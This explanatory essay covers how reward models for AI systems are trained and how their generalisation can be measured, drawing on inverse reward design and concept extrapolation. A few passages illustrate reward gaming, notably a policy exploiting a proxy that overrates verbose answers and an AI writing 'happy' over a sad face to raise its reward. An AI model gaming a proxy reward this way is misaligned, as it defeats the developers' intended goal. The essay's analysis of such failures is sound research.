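# Measuring how well a reward model generalises when the reward defines the task

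## What a reward model is and what measuring generalisation requires

A reward model is a learned function that takes an AI system's output, usually together with the prompt behind it, and returns a number that developers treat as a grade. They train a system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well, or they sample many outputs and keep the highest-scoring ones. The reward model eventually receives inputs unlike any in its training data, so developers want to know how well it generalises, meaning how accurate its scores remain in a new domain (a kind of input and output, such as English chat, Python code or photographs).

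In some domains, it is unclear what would make a reward model's scores correct. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to favour short text over long text and then gives it two photographs. The model scores each one, but no score is plainly right or wrong because nobody has settled what shortness means for a photograph.

### What the scores are for

The most familiar use of a reward model is training a policy. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model tuned to follow instructions, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI trained a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then gave the policy about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and reinforcement learning shifted the policy towards higher-scoring responses. In the basic version,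 the only other term was a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the reward model had overrated some kind of response, the penalty would have limited how far the policy shifted towards it, but nothing in that phase would have corrected the score.

A developer can also leave the policy as it is, sample several responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, lists this as best-of-N.

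Generalisation matters most when a reward model's scores replace human judgement that people cannot supply, for example on a program too long for anyone to review. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a weaker reward model is trained on labelled pairs and then labels the better of two responses in new data, and a stronger model learns from those labels. If people cannot check the new data, the stronger model learns from the mistaken labels too. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that the practical effectiveness of reward models depends on generalisation to unseen prompts and shifting distributions.

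### Training on pairs

A typical reward model is trained on triples of a prompt, the response that a labeller chose, and the response that the labeller rejected. The data contain no scores because, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains, people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, which makes each pair cheap to label. The reward model was a language model whose final layer OpenAI had replaced with one that outputs a single number.

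To get from pairs to a training signal, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces back to a paper by Bradley and Terry of 1952. Statisticians first used it to estimate the ability of players from the results of their matches; here the responses are the players. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses to it, and r(x, y) for the score. The model puts the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ at

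P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half.

Say the reward model gives the first response 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 labellers in 100 would pick the first response. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if the labeller picked the first response, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, if the labeller picked the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

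### The scores have no fixed zero

Only differences enter the formula, and this has an awkward consequence. Add 1,000 to both scores in the example. The responses now have 1,002.0 and 1,000.5, the difference is still 1.5, and the loss has not moved. The amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt. Let c be any function of the prompt alone and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

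The offset cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. No quantity of pairwise data, however clean, can favour r over r′.

Reinforcement learning does not separate them either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent and proves that they share an optimal policy under the usual objective (reward minus the drift penalty). The optimal policy weights each response by its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then divides by the sum of those weights over all responses to the prompt. Adding an offset c to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies each weight by the same e^(c/β), which cancels in the division. OpenAI used this freedom when it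 trained InstructGPT, shifting the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning so that the responses its labellers had written averaged zero.

If c(x) is 5 for prompts that ask for Python code and 0 for chat prompts, the loss on every pair stays the same, but the average score on Python rises by 5. A developer who finds an average of 6.2 on Python and 1.4 on chat therefore cannot conclude that the Python responses are better, or that the reward model is more reliable on Python. The spread of the scores is less arbitrary than their level. Doubling both scores in the worked example raises the difference to 3.0 and the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95, and these two predictions can be tested against the data.

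In practice the offsets carry some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled the responses, four per prompt, and kept the 30 percent with the highest raw scores, regardless of prompt. Six reward models selected sets with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the mean score of some separately generated responses to the same prompt, which preserves the order within each prompt and changes only how prompts compare with each other. The average ratings of the selected sets fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was generally larger for the three models trained on pairs, at 0.15 to 0.33 points, than for the three trained on ratings. The offsets of the pair-trained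 models therefore carried information even though a loss on pairs, unlike a loss on ratings, does not determine the offset.

That helps anyone filtering data, but it does not justify comparing averages. On HelpSteer2, a successor dataset, between 34 and 64 percent of the variance in the same six models' scores lay between prompts, while the share for human ratings was about zero. Large differences in average score between prompts therefore corresponded to almost no difference in how people rated the responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could distinguish informative offsets from uninformative ones only because they had human ratings for both datasets.

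### Pairwise accuracy

An offset doesn't change how a reward model ranks the responses to a single prompt, so researchers usually measure that ranking. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts ties as half correct. Under that rule, a reward model that orders 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and ties on 20 has an accuracy of 81 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent.

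The measure is coarse because a pair that the model barely gets right counts as much as one it gets right by a wide margin. The score also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. One reward model from Dong and colleagues scored 99.4 percent on a set of chat pairs and 65.1 percent on a harder set. The measure also requires someone to have said which response in each pair is better.

### Generalisation in an ordinary classifier

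Talk of generalisation comes from supervised learning, where a classifier f takes an input X and guesses its label Y. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines generalisation error as an expected loss,

R(f) = E[loss(Y, f(X))].

R(f) is the classifier's average loss over freshly drawn inputs, where the loss compares its guess with the true label Y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the probability of a mistake. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), among others, uses the same phrase for the gap between R(f) and the average loss on the training data. Both definitions require Y, because the loss can't be calculated without it.

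Nobody can compute R(f) exactly, because it covers inputs that haven't been collected. Researchers estimate it on a test set. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that treating this estimate as R(f) itself can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same data, and distribution shift.

Handwritten digit recognition shows how generalisation can be measured when the correct answers are known. For decades researchers have tested digit classifiers on MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images and a standard test set of 10,000. Its creators had prepared 50,000 more test images, which were then lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original archive of handwriting and used them to test a small neural network on images that no one had been able to tune for. The network got 0.82 percent of the usual test images wrong and 1.08 percent of the recovered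 ones, with margins of error of 0.2 and 0.1 points, so the two rates are barely distinguishable. Yadav and Bottou could make this comparison because each recovered image was labelled with a known digit.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. For example, in the first release of the archive behind MNIST, Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students had written the test digits, which were considerably harder to recognise. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups to remove this difference. A classifier trained only on the employees' digits may well do badly on the students'. But the correct label for a student's sloppy seven is still "seven", and people can read it. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), humans recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST. A researcher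 can therefore count it as a mistake when the classifier labels that seven "one".

Larger shifts work the same way. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the training and test data differ as they do in real use: tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, satellite images from different regions and years. A classifier of land use in the satellite images generalised badly, reaching 55.3 percent accuracy in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa. The paper defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with their labels, so the correct labels for a new hospital's slides are part of the definition of that domain. This assumption is harmless for tumours, because whether a slide contains one does not depend on the classifier or on where its training data came from.

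### Labels for preferences

For a reward model, the counterpart of the label is the correct order of a pair of responses. Where labellers can judge new pairs, a researcher can test a reward model much as Yadav and Bottou tested their network. This covers the important shift that occurs as a policy trains on the scores and its responses move away from the ones labellers originally compared, sometimes very far. Dong and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's work on Claude in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the starting policy passed e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The remedy is to show people the new responses and collect new comparisons, which is laborious.

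Preference labels are less certain than digit labels, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that they are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, which implies a rough ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. If a share p of labellers takes the majority side on a pair, two independent labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.73 when p = 0.84. So even a reward model that always ordered responses as the majority does would match an individual labeller at most about 84 percent of the time.

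The correct order also depends on what labellers are asked to prioritise. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness while training InstructGPT, but for the final evaluation it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Given the same pair of responses to a dangerous question, labellers could prefer the candid one under the first instruction and the other under the second. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, concludes more broadly that reward models that encode one organisation's policies are not comparable with those of another, because the right judgement depends on the application and the rules that govern it.

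*Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a robotics reward model that scores progress on a task from camera images. When the model was trained on opening a drawer and tested on closing one, its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers could measure this drop because they had a ground-truth reward for closing the drawer. They had no such reward for the physical hardware, so they show images from the two cameras beside the model's predictions and give no accuracy figure.

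## The argument that a reward model has no generalisation error of its own

Many reward models have no counterpart to the ground-truth reward for closing the drawer, and a sceptic can argue that such models have no generalisation error to measure. Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form, though its parts are familiar:

1. Generalisation error is disagreement with the correct output on new inputs.
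2. For a reward, the task fixes which scores are correct.
3. The reward model encodes the task.

The reward model itself therefore supposedly determines which scores are correct. Its scores would then either be correct everywhere by definition or have no independent fact to match. Either way, it could not make a mistake in a new domain.

The first premise is the textbook definition in words, and the premise about the task is hard to deny. Nobody can say whether a 300-word essay is better than a 3,000-word one without knowing whether the task was to summarise or to be thorough. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the reward model encodes the task.

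### The reward as the definition of the task

The best case for that claim comes from reinforcement learning, which usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores the states. Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function and the transition probabilities together determine the optimal policy exactly, without a separate description of the task.

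Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour, starts from the same idea. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the method, quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's description of the reward function in 2000 as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng repeat the phrase and call it a presupposition of the entire field.

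Motorway driving shows why a reward might be called "transferable". Traffic is different each time, so a car that replays an expert's route will fail, but one with a reward for keeping its distance and making good time can work out what to do in traffic the expert never met. If the reward carries over to the new traffic and defines good driving there, then asking whether it is still correct seems like asking whether the rules of chess define checkmate correctly.

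Yet Abbeel and Ng do not treat the rewards they learn as definitions. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise a "true" reward R\*, a weighted sum of known features such as collisions and time in the middle lane, with unknown weights w\*. Write μ(π) for the list of how much of each feature a policy π accumulates on average, counting later steps for less, and μ_E for the expert's list. The value of π under weights w is then w·μ(π). If the learner's list lies within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1,

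|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The true weights satisfy that condition, so the policy does nearly as well as the expert under R\*, even though R\* remains unknown. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover R\*. In their framework, R\* defines the task, and a learned reward can differ from it.

Their remarks on practice fit this reading. They report that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until it produces the behaviour they want, which would be impossible if the reward were the engineers' only idea of good behaviour. In driving, the true reward might be "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but very hard to write as a function of the car's position and speed.

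Defining the task by its reward also requires choosing which reward to use. The abstract of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) names "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. One of them, as The Gradient's introduction notes, is the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. If a learned reward defined the task merely because the algorithm produced it, an all-zero reward would define a driving task in which even driving into a ditch was optimal. Ng and Russell instead suggest heuristics for choosing a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from worse behaviour.

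### Specifications and estimates

A reward can be either a specification or an estimate, and the word "encodes" does not distinguish the two. A specification defines the task by stipulation, so it cannot be wrong about the task. An estimate is learned from data about a target and can be wrong about that target. The target is a ranking of outputs that the reward is supposed to reproduce, and it is fixed independently of the reward.

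An essay competition could decide which entry is shortest with a program that splits each text into words at the spaces and returns minus the number of words. If the program defines brevity, it cannot misjudge an entry. A page of Chinese, which has no spaces between words, would score −1 and count as one of the shortest entries possible. If the organisers object that the page obviously contains more than one word, they are judging the program by a standard outside it, which means the program was never their definition of the task.

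A network trained on human preferences is an estimate, so it can be wrong in the ordinary sense. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses the usual vocabulary, in which a ground truth reward "exactly defines the intended objective" and a proxy, such as a learned reward model, stands in for it because people find the ground truth difficult to specify. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that one reward model ordered 72.3 percent of pairs correctly on familiar data and 65.69 percent after researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The second figure makes sense only if one response in each pair is still better after the replacement, however the network scores them.

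*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example of such an estimate being right for the wrong reasons. The researchers trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, using moves by an expert policy. Its output closely matched the true reward on moves from that world, but after examining which parts of the image affected the output, they concluded that the network computed a different function. They then described a changed world containing an object that destroys the goal. The learned reward would draw an agent to that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward. The researchers could call this a failure because the grid world came with its own reward code, a specification that served as the target of the estimate.

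Suppose a developer trains a policy using only the preference network's scores. As with InstructGPT, nothing in that training corrects the scores, so if the network overrates long-winded answers, a policy that learns to be long-winded is doing what the training rewards. The network therefore acts as a specification during training. It is still an estimate for the developer, who hopes that raising the proxy score will also raise the ground-truth score, which may not happen.

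Theoretical work keeps these two standpoints apart. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward expresses the designer's preferences and is unknown to the agent. It is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes a designer who has preferences from an agent that receives a learning signal, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. For instance, a developer might learn from users that a program deletes their files, while the reward model scored only the program's source code.

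So the meaning of "encodes" has shifted. The word counter encodes the competition's task as a rule does, because the task is just whatever the program computes. The preference network encodes people's preferences as a map encodes a coastline, so it can be wrong. In the training run, the network encodes the task only in the sense that its scores determine which outputs training makes more likely. The sceptic's conclusion that the scores are correct by definition requires the first sense. The premise is believable for real reward models because they carry information about preferences and because policies train on their scores, but neither fact makes a score correct.

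The sceptic can reply, correctly, that a developer is free to declare the preference network the definition of the task. This position is consistent, but the developer could then never treat people's dislike of the outputs the network favours as a reason to retrain it. Developers who collect fresh comparisons when a policy drifts away from the old data are correcting the network, so they do not regard it as the definition.

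### Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a reward that an engineer writes by hand is an observation about what the engineer wanted, "rather than the definition", and that it needs interpreting in light of the environments the engineer had in mind. They compare this to conversation, where people who hear that some of the apples are red usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

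Inverse Reward Design gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a pot of gold quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects dirt and grass and writes a reward for them, but forgets about lava, which the robot later encounters. The method tries to infer what she would have wanted by assuming that designers tend to choose rewards that produce behaviour that is good by their true standards in the environment they are designing for.

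The following numbers are invented. Alice's written reward gives 10 points for the gold, subtracts 1 for each step on grass, and gives 0 for lava. The robot's software first works out that, in the environment Alice planned for, this reward leads the robot to reach the gold after two steps on grass and none on lava. It then scores this behaviour under different candidates for the true reward. One candidate is identical to Alice's written reward and gives 10 − 2 = 8. Another also subtracts 100 for each step on lava, and gives 10 − 2 − (100 × 0) = 8.

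The method then compares how well each candidate explains Alice's choice. Write φ̃ for the feature counts of the behaviour that her reward produces (gold 1, grass 2, lava 0), w for a candidate's weights, P(w) for the candidate's probability before anyone sees her reward, and β for how good a designer she is assumed to be. The probability of the candidate afterwards is

P(w | her reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

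Z(w) adds up the same exponential over the rewards that Alice could have written instead, so scoring all behaviour highly does not make a candidate more likely. No behaviour in the planned environment touches lava, so the exponential and Z(w) are both the same for the two candidates. Her reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and if the candidates were equally likely before, they still are.

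The last step is to choose a route without knowing which candidate is right. Suppose the direct route crosses three lava cells and no grass, and a detour has four steps on grass. Under the reward as written, the direct route scores 10 and the detour 6, so a robot maximising that reward would drive into the lava. Under the candidate that penalises lava, the direct route scores 10 − 300 = −290 and the detour still scores 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot judge each route by its lowest score under any candidate and pick the route where that score is highest, so it takes the detour.

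The researchers tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland, measuring how often the robot ended up on lava. In the version closest to a modern reward model, the robot had no lava detector. Each terrain type produced a list of 50 numbers, and the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples drawn from the target, dirt and grass. The score for lava was whatever that fit returned. Inverse reward design still kept the robot off the lava in this setting. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into one of the known terrains before scoring it. The method then had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's output and also work out how uncertain that reward was, which is harder.

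The method requires the true reward, or something near it, to be among the candidates. The researchers note that if the robot saw terrain as raw colour values, probably no candidate would represent the true reward well. They used only linear rewards and a simple model of designers' mistakes. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

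The sceptic's argument depends most on the assumption that a true reward exists and covers the new terrain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the designer as knowing this reward "implicitly". That is reasonable for lava, since Alice would object to a melted robot even though she never thought about it beforehand. But the method doesn't prove that every written reward stands for something else. The organisers of the essay competition may want only the lowest word count. Inspecting the function can't settle whether a reward is a specification, because that depends on what people are prepared to hold it to.

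### Accuracy relative to a target

What survives of the sceptic's argument is that a reward model has no generalisation error on its own. The error is a relation between the reward model, a target and a pair of domains: the one it was trained on and the one where someone wants to use it. Let r be the reward model, T the target and D a set of pairs from some domain. Pairwise accuracy is then

acc(r, T, D) = (number of pairs in D that r orders as T does) ÷ (number of pairs in D).

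For a training domain A and a new domain B, the loss in generalising is acc(r, T, A) − acc(r, T, B).

The published definitions contain the same elements, though not always explicitly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* writes accuracy as a function of the reward model and a set of preferences. It has no separate symbol for the target, which is contained in the labels for chosen and rejected responses. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) makes the target explicit for robot tasks. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs of moments per task and labelled each pair by which moment had the higher ground-truth reward.

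An invented example shows how much depends on T. A reward model trained on chat replies always scores the shorter of two replies higher. In ten pairs of replies from its training domain, the shorter reply is also the more useful one nine times. On ten pairs of working Python programs, the model also scores the shorter program higher every time, but that program is the more useful one in only four pairs. In the other six, the shorter program leaves out error handling that users need.

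| Target | Accuracy on chat | Accuracy on Python | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter output is better | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| The more useful output is better | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

The scores are the same in both rows, but the model has generalised perfectly as a measure of brevity and now does worse than chance as a measure of usefulness. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which row to report.

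The formula also accounts for both halves of the sceptic's conclusion. If r itself replaces T, accuracy is 100 percent on any set of pairs that r does not score as ties. This is true of every reward model, even one that assigns an arbitrary number to each output, so being correct by definition does not show that a reward model is good. If there is no T for the new domain, the formula is undefined, which is different from an error of zero and gives a developer no evidence that the model generalises well.

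Work on learned rewards in robotics and control uses similar definitions. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in every one of them, a policy trained on it comes within ε of the best possible result under the expert's reward. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) judge how well learned rewards generalise by whether policies succeed at the task in new settings. In their simplest task, the agent's goal was to reach the centre of a plane, whichever reward the network had learned. A standard method gave high rewards only near the demonstrated paths, which was little help to an agent starting elsewhere. Their own method more than doubled the success rate of earlier ones in difficult new settings.

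The pair of domains matters even when no one disputes the target. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake in one kitchen. If the robot will only ever work in that kitchen, two rewards that produce the same behaviour there are equally good. In another kitchen, with options the first one lacked, the two rewards may produce different behaviour, so it matters which is the true one.

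*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a severe version of this. Suppose that in the training environment an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for arriving at either. Another gives 1,001 for X and −999 for Y. Both average 1 point, so a learning method that depends only on the average cannot distinguish them. If, in a new environment, X becomes slightly more likely, with odds of 51 to 49, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 21. With its two values swapped, the second would average −19. The theorem is that wherever the odds differ, a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can have any average in the new one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result, showing that after even a slight change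 in the odds, or in how steeply the agent discounts later rewards, a learned reward is no longer guaranteed to be mostly accurate.

These theorems rule out guarantees, but a particular reward model may still do well in a new environment. Testing whether it does requires correct answers to compare its scores with, and those answers may be unknown or may not exist. If a program is too long for anyone to review, people may not know whether it contains a security hole, but it either does or doesn't, so a reward model that scores it highly for safety is right or wrong. If a reward for brevity is used to rank two photographs, it is unclear whether a correct ranking exists.

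## What a brevity reward could mean on images

Most people can tell which of two texts is shorter without deciding what to count. A 100-word message takes up less storage than a 1,000-word report, mentions fewer things and takes less time to read. A brevity reward could therefore favour fewer stored bytes (a byte rule), fewer things mentioned (a content rule) or less time to take in (a time rule). All three rules rank ordinary text in the same order, so a developer who trains a reward model to favour short text has no reason to choose between them.

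### A blank canvas and a crowd

Applying a brevity reward to images requires choosing what counts as brief. Uncompressed, at three bytes a pixel, a plain white canvas of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels takes up 48 MB, while a 200 by 200 photograph of a crowd takes up 120 kB. Suppose the photograph shows 60 people, and a viewer needs 50 seconds to look them over but only one second for the canvas.

| Rule | Blank canvas | Crowd | Briefer image |
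|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer stored bytes | 48 MB | 120 kB | Crowd |
| Fewer things shown | 0 | 60 | Canvas |
| Less time to take in | 1 second | 50 seconds | Canvas |

A reward model that scores the crowd higher ranks this pair correctly under the byte rule but incorrectly under the other two, so whether it has failed to generalise depends on which rule is used.

Stating the rule more exactly, as a byte count, helps less than one might expect. Uncompressed, the canvas takes more bytes than the crowd. But an image format could store the canvas in 11 bytes, three for the colour and eight for the width and height, while the crowd would need more, so counting after compression reverses the ranking. If the developer instead shrinks every image to 200 by 200 and counts uncompressed bytes, the two tie. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) claims that the only concepts that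 never break down in new conditions are those with a mathematical formulation. A byte count is mathematical, and it can be applied to images. But somebody still has to decide which bytes to count, and for images that decision can change the ranking, which it rarely does for two ordinary texts.

### Undefined, underdetermined and unwanted extensions

An extension of a target is a rule that carries it from a domain where it is settled to one where it is not. A preference for short text has many possible extensions to images because it is compatible with any ranking of them. Ten photographs can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. The important question is whether anyone has a reason to accept a particular extension.

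Sometimes the target is undefined in the new domain. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI system's concepts could carry over to new circumstances, gives an example from physics in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Air and fire, as the ancient Greeks understood them, have no real successor in modern physics, even though some predictions the Greeks made with them still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will fall.

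Captioned photographs are an intermediate case. When two outputs have the same photograph, a preference for short text favours the one with the shorter caption. The preference gives no order for outputs that have the same caption but different photographs. A developer can measure accuracy on pairs that share a photograph and should leave out the other pairs, since counting them as errors or successes would be arbitrary.

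In other domains, several extensions fit equally well. Armstrong's example is temperature. The physicist's quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the study of how heat feels both grew out of the everyday observation that it is hot today. Brevity in speech has the same problem on a smaller scale. If one speaker says 200 words in 60 seconds and another says 150 words in 75 seconds, the first takes less time but uses more words. The developer can settle this by remembering what the reward was for. Seconds are the right measure if it was meant to save listeners' time, and words are if it was meant to reduce the cost of printing transcripts.

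An extension can also be clear and still unwanted. Programmers would agree about which program was shorter in the earlier example, where some Python programs were shorter because they left out error handling. A developer who dislikes such programs needs a different target, and collecting more examples of short programs would only reinforce the problem.

It is not obvious whether brevity in photographs is an underdetermined target or an undefined one. The target is underdetermined if people regard at least two of the three rules as ways for a picture to be brief. If nobody would call one photograph briefer than another on any grounds, the target is undefined, and the rules are just three measurements that happen to agree on text.

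### When features come apart

Armstrong calls what happens between the text and the photographs "model splintering", his term for cases in which the features behind a goal or a reward function break down. He uses "concept extrapolation" for whatever carries the concept across the break. The primer by Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, uses death as its main illustration. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably came with it. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI with the old definition would wrongly arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

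Reward splintering, which the primer also calls value splintering, is the version of this that matters for a reward model. Several rewards fit the labelled data but give different results elsewhere. With a brevity reward, the features that splinter are the number of bytes, the number of things mentioned and time.

Armstrong's toy example uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". Labelling these pictures happy or sad cannot show whether the reward is for the smile or for the word. This matters once the AI can change the text, because it can then write "happy" across a miserable face. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark in which the system has to generate several possible meanings for its reward once it finds that face and text no longer match.

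Armstrong concludes that unlabelled data can shorten a long list of candidates by showing which features actually occur separately. He considers images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, since the upper left curve of the top zero would be enough on its own. If the system sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it needs to distinguish top from bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves have been swapped, it needs to distinguish the halves.

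A developer may not need to decide whether the byte rule matters for brevity. If all the images are uncompressed and 200 by 200 pixels, the rule ranks every pair as a tie. The developer has to decide only if the collection mixes large, empty images with small, crowded ones.

Armstrong has two main suggestions for acting once there are several candidates: ask people which one they meant, or combine the candidates conservatively. The second resembles the worst-case planning in inverse reward design, although he mentions a gentler version that adds the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Say that a developer converts the byte rule and the time rule into scores between 0 and 1. The canvas gets 0.01 for bytes and 0.9 for time, the crowd gets 0.9 and 0.2, and a blank square of 200 by 200 pixels gets 0.9 and 0.9. The combined scores are

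- canvas: ln 0.01 + ln 0.9 ≈ −4.71
- crowd: ln 0.9 + ln 0.2 ≈ −1.71
- small blank square: ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 ≈ −0.21.

The small blank square ranks first, which is sensible because both rules favour it. The order of the other two depends on how the developer converts megabytes into scores. With a more lenient conversion that gave the canvas 0.5 for bytes, its total would be −0.80 and it would rank above the crowd. Armstrong describes conservative combination as a placeholder rather than a full method. It is a way to choose outputs that are acceptable under several interpretations, but it doesn't show whether a reward model ranked the canvas and the crowd correctly.

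Asking people has limits too. A person can compare two photographs and give an opinion, but asking works less well if the features that no longer occur together are abstract ones inside a network, which nobody knows how to display. The system must also detect when it should ask. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may have learned to sort by colour. It would then fail on white cats, even though its input is still pixels and its features are unchanged. A detector that monitors the system's model of the world for changes would find none. Most reward models are in this position, because a developer trains them once and then applies them with fixed weights.

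The most natural extension of a reward is sometimes wrong. For example, the simplest extension of a reward for short emails covers everything in the email, including the legal notice at the bottom, which the company's lawyers want left alone. A system that looked only for simple extensions would find no ambiguity here and would shorten the notice.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

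In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a procedure for a similar problem. He calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces the model used to define its goal. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a given temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

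One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signals it receives are only a proxy for those effects.

His own method translates states. Let U be the goal, a function that gives a number to each state of the old model. Let φ be a map that takes each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The goal in the new model is then U composed with φ:

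U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states o.

The method depends on choosing φ well. De Blanc wants the two models to be able to simulate each other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should lead to the same sensor readings. He measures the mismatches with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps in both directions that make the total small.

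He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four positions, its sensors distinguish only the left end, the right end and anywhere in between, and its goal is to be at the right end. The agent then gets a new model with five positions. After ten runs of the search from random starting points, the best map sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old interior positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Composing this map with the goal gives 1 for the right end and 0 for everything else, as most people would expect.

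The goal in the corridor happens to be easy, since the agent can sense the right end in both models. Suppose its goal had been the position next to the left end. The same map would give that position a value of 1 in the new corridor, but it would also give the middle position about 0.5. The middle would have this value only because the search had matched positions that look alike to the agent.

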